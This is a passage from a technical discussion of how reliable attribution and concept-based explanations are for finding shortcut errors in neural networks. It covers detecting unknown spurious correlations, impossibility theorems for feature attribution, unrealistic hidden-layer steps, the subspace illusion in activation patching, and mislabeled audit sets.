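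Comparing removal of the concept with removal of random directions is a stronger test, but the result depends on how the random directions are chosen. In a layer of 512 activations, a random vector typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the one direction that affects a two-class margin. A step along the gradient changes the margin about 23 times as much as a random step of the same length, so a concept can easily beat random vectors. Vitry and colleagues used other concepts from the same bank, which is a fairer comparison. Even then, a gain may come from a general shift towards one class, as on CelebA.

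Changing the picture gives the most direct evidence about cause. For a waterbird on bamboo, one can paste the same bird onto the sea and run the whole network again. Pasting it onto a different forest as well helps check whether the cutting and pasting changes the answer by itself.

We sometimes don't need new pictures to test what caused a group of errors. By the earlier estimate, the unmodified Waterbirds networks of Vitry and colleagues misclassified 54.1% of waterbirds on land and about 7.7% on water. If the birds on the two backgrounds are otherwise alike, at least $54.1-7.7=46.4$ points of the errors on land, or 86% of them, come from birds that the networks would have classified correctly on water. This is good evidence, obtained without an attribution method, that the background caused most of the errors on land. It doesn't identify the concept vector responsible or which individual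 errors the background caused.

### When the user doesn't know the shortcut

In a test with a planted shortcut, the experimenter knows what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked what happens when the user doesn't. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of ten dog breeds, and tied one class to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. For a signal tied to class $j$, they measured

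$$P\big(\text{network answers } j \text{ once the signal is added}\;\big|\;\text{it did not answer } j \text{ before}\big).$$

A network counted as relying on the shortcut if this score was above 0.85, and as normal if the score was below 0.1 for every signal and class. The score is itself a test of cause, because measuring it involves changing the image.

They compared heatmaps by structural similarity, where 1 means identical, and treated 0.2 to 0.4 as weak. The table shows the results for the plain gradient and the hospital tag.

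| Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut network on tagged pictures, and a map marking only the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Normal network on tagged pictures, and a map marking only the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Shortcut and normal networks, on pictures without the tag | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.42 |

The heatmaps highlight a tag that is in the picture, but they do so almost as strongly for a network that ignores the tag as for one that uses it. On the dogs, they highlight it more strongly for the network that ignores it. With the blurred background, the figures in the first row fall to 0.21, 0.13 and 0.29.

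The last row is harder to interpret. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that pictures without the tag wouldn't alert a user, but two of the three similarities are weak by their own scale, so the maps did differ. Maps from two normal networks trained from different random starts might differ just as much, and the measure doesn't include that comparison as a baseline. In any case, a user with one network has no normal network to compare it with.

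TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested those concepts, but not the blur. When the bank contained only ordinary medical concepts, a statistical test found no difference between the scores of normal and shortcut networks. Influence functions ranked tagged training pictures highly only if the user started from a tagged picture.

In a study with 200 people, participants rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a network for deployment. Among those who hadn't heard about possible shortcuts, the median rating for the shortcut network was 4 without an explanation and 3 with any of the three kinds of explanation. The median for the normal network stayed at 4 with heatmaps or TCAV, so these two made people slightly more doubtful about the shortcut network specifically, and "ineffective" is a little too strong. But a neutral rating wouldn't stop anyone from deploying the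 shortcut network. Its median fell to 2 only when participants knew about possible shortcuts and were shown TCAV explanations.

Later work hasn't settled the question. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare all types of explanation when the shortcut is unknown, and argues that some may be effective. In *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), Fel reports that heatmaps were enough for real users to identify biases in simple settings but were of little use in complex ones. Vitry and colleagues' method doesn't need a named shortcut, but a person still has to recognise the shortcut in the patches, and could easily fail to if it is a blurred background.

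### What the impossibility theorem rules out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than guessing at some questions about effects. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output for the input minus its average output on a baseline. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function and baseline values. Integrated gradients and SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features, have both properties.

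A small example shows the problem. Let $w$ be the amount of water, with a baseline of 0 and a picture at $w=1$, and compare two score functions:

$$f_A(w)=w,\qquad f_B(w)=2w-4\,\text{ReLU}(w-0.75).$$

Both scores are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the picture, so any complete method gives water an attribution of 1 in both. But a little more water raises the first score and lowers the second. Adding the same function of shape to both scores still leaves water's attribution at 1, because of linearity.

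The proof needs two assumptions. The feature must be able to vary around its current value, with a baseline that has some weight outside the range of interest. The class of models must also be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with simple piecewise-linear behaviour outside it, which ReLU networks of reasonable size satisfy. Then for any two different behaviours near the input, there are models that show them and have the same attribution. For any test based only on the attribution,

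$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

where the two terms are the worst-case rates of correctly recognising each behaviour. A coin flip does equally well.

The theorem covers the worst case over a whole class of models, so it doesn't show that integrated gradients are wrong for a particular network. For linear models, they are right. The theorem becomes relevant when the network is cut early enough that the head contains ReLU layers.

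The plain gradient isn't complete, so the theorem doesn't cover it. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it always detects sensitivity to a small enough change, but the proof doesn't extend to larger changes. They tested changes of up to 10% of a feature's range on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all the tests. Simpler local methods, including the gradient, sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images. The image tests changed one pixel at a time, which barely affects most networks, so they may not predict how well these methods work for concept directions that shift many activations together.

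The way out is to measure the behaviour in question. Suppose we want to know whether the output changes by at least $\epsilon$ somewhere within a distance $\delta$, and the output can't change faster than $K$ per unit. With $n$ random evaluations, Bilodeau and colleagues get no false alarms and a detection rate of at least

$$1-\Big(1-\frac{2\epsilon}{K\delta}\Big)^n .$$

For $\epsilon=0.01$, $\delta=0.05$ and $K=1$, five evaluations along a single direction give 92%. With ten features that can change together, the estimate is roughly 20,000 evaluations. This is another reason to rerun the head along a few concept directions rather than infer the result from an attribution.

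Arora and colleagues argue that the theorem does not apply to their learned rankings for the same reason. The user chooses a loss that expresses the question, and training optimises that loss directly. Adding a constant to all their scores also leaves the ranking unchanged, so the scores don't have to sum to any particular value.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) concerns a different problem. When features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no single ranking can be faithful, stable and complete. An analyst studying one trained network can accept this limit, but the ranking may change if the network is retrained.

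### Steps that no picture could produce

Direct measurement supports a claim about the effect of altering a representation, but there may be no picture that produces the altered representation. An adversarial perturbation is a small change that a person would hardly notice, computed to alter a network's answer. The standard way to find one is to follow the loss gradient, and a gradient probe does the same in a hidden layer.

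Suppose 512 activations each have a standard deviation of 1, and the two classes' head weights differ by 0.05 for each activation. Shifting every activation by 0.08 in the favourable direction, only 8% of its standard deviation, raises the margin by about 2, since $512\times0.05\times0.08=2.05$. The step has length 1.8, while two pictures with independent activations would typically be about 32 apart. The step therefore passes a check on its length and may correct the error, but it corresponds to no visible property. If we then express it in terms of a concept bank, the concept names may describe an accidental sum of tiny changes.

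An analyst therefore has to check a step's direction as well as its length. One way is to split the step into components along the directions in which real representations vary, then divide each component by the typical variation in that direction. A large result in a direction where real representations hardly vary is a sign that the step may have produced an unrealistic representation.

Gat, Lorberbom and colleagues (2022) restrict the possible changes instead in *Latent Space Explanation by Intervention*. They train an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and rebuilds it, to turn each representation into a list of on/off values. They then flip one value, rebuild the representation and draw a picture from it. The rebuilt representation should stay closer to real ones because the autoencoder learned from them, but this isn't guaranteed. One flip may also change several properties.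 In their example with the label "attractive", both age and gender seemed to matter.

### The subspace illusion

A direction can have a strong effect even if the network doesn't normally use it to carry the property. Makelov and colleagues explain how this happens with activation patching along a single direction. The direction can combine a disconnected part, which differs between the two inputs but has no effect on later layers, with a dormant part, which can affect the output but doesn't differ between the inputs. Because patching moves the representation along the whole direction, a difference in the disconnected part also changes the dormant part, which then changes the output.

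We can reproduce this by adding a third activation, fog, to the bird classifier and giving it a head weight of zero. The waterbird on land is at $(1.5,\ 0,\ 0)$ on a clear day and $(1.5,\ 0,\ 1)$ in fog. The margin is $-0.5$ both times, so fog makes no difference. Now suppose that an analyst has the direction $v=(0,\ 0.6,\ 0.8)$ for "fog". The two pictures differ by 0.8 along $v$, and patching that difference into the clear picture gives

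$$(1.5,\ 0,\ 0)+0.8\,v=(1.5,\ 0.48,\ 0.64).$$

Adding "fog" raises the margin to 0.46, and the classifier then identifies the bird correctly, although real fog has no effect on its answer.

In an image classifier with two classes and a linear head, only one direction in a 512-dimensional layer affects the margin. A concept direction can easily separate its example pictures through activations in the other 511 dimensions, which have no effect on the margin.

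Makelov and colleagues found the effect in GPT-2 Small on a task where the model must supply the correct one of two names. They learned two directions meant to encode the order of the names, one in an MLP layer that earlier work considered unimportant and one in the running vector between blocks. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A value above 100% means that the preference reversed on average.

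| What they patched | MLP layer | Running vector |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 123.6% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part that later weights read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 13.9% |

Patching the direction in the MLP layer has a large effect, although patching the whole layer doesn't. Removing the ignored part of the direction eliminates most of this effect. In the running vector, most of the effect remains after the same removal, and Makelov and colleagues regard that direction as faithful.

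The illusion also applies to weights. Makelov and colleagues show that a patch along one direction has approximately the same effect as a rank-one edit, which adds the product of one column and one row to a weight matrix. This may explain why Hase and colleagues found that edits can work in layers where the fact doesn't seem to be stored. A weight update from a single picture is also rank-one.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the cases found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some merit, because the activations that later weights ignore don't depend on the choice of units, but the rest of a direction does, since it must be at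 right angles to them. Makelov and colleagues also say that the distinction is artificial in their toy network, where rotating the hidden layer swaps the roles. But whether or not the fog example counts as an illusion, the patch corrects the error and real fog doesn't, so the patch is not evidence that missing fog caused the error.

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, provide a simpler check, which is to compare the effect of patching the direction with the effect of patching the whole layer. To first order, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole, so one part's effect can exceed the whole's only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the fog example, patching the direction raises the margin by 0.96, and the rest of the change, which brings background from 0.48 back to 0, lowers it by 0.96. By this standard, even the faithful direction in the running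 vector has a somewhat inflated effect, at 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole layer.

They trace most of the excess to the training objective. Cross-entropy loss keeps falling as the effect grows, and just before the output of one small model, a direction trained with this loss had three times the effect of replacing the whole input. Changing only the objective, so that training aimed to match the effect of replacing the whole input, removed most of the excess across fourteen models. CCE also minimises a cross-entropy loss, so the effects of its concept combinations should be compared with that of replacing the whole input too, though its penalties and limits restrain it.

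The same problem affects benchmarks that test whether a direction carries a concept. CausalGym, RAVEL and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, all for language models, score methods by how strongly or how often an intervention produces the intended output. On CausalGym, the most successful method typically scores two to three times as high as patching the whole state. Tanyel and Ayvaz find that this lead comes from an excessive effect, not from a better place to intervene. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore evidence that the intervention changes the output, but much weaker evidence about what caused the model's original output.

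### Missing concepts and wrong labels

When the real cause is missing from the concept bank, a related concept can be blamed instead and still pass every test of effect. A partial check is to calculate how much of the loss gradient the bank covers. In the bird classifier, the gradient is proportional to $(1,\ 2)$, so a bank with only shape covers $1/(1+4)=20\%$ of the gradient's squared length. Low coverage shows that the bank is incomplete, though high coverage doesn't show that the names are right.

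Building the bank automatically doesn't guarantee that the cause is in it. Adebayo and colleagues tried ACE, a method that cuts pictures into segments and groups them into concepts. The hospital tag became a separate segment in only 25% of the examples, and the segmentation didn't work for stripes or blur. Vitry and colleagues use fixed patches, which don't depend on segmentation, but they assume that every label in the audit set is correct.

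Wrong labels matter more here than in an accuracy score, because mislabelled pictures make up a larger share of the apparent errors than of the whole audit set. Suppose that 1% of 10,000 audit pictures have the wrong label and that a two-class network recognises the true class 95% of the time. It makes 495 real errors on the correctly labelled pictures. It also recognises the true class of 95 of the 100 mislabelled pictures, and these count as errors because the labels are wrong. About 16% of the apparent errors are therefore not real errors. For a network with 99% accuracy, the share is half.

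Mislabeled pictures can make a defining feature, such as the bird's shape, look like a shortcut. A clear waterbird on water that is mislabeled "landbird" counts as a false positive for "waterbird", and a long probe switches off both shape and background. A landbird on land that is mislabeled "waterbird" counts as a false negative, and the probe switches both on. If all the real errors are shortcut errors, the bias score for shape equals the share of wrong labels among the apparent errors. With the 0.55 threshold, the method would flag shape once that share exceeded 55%.

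Only the apparent errors need checking, which means 590 pictures in the first example instead of 10,000. The people who check them shouldn't see the network's answer, or they may be tempted to agree with it.
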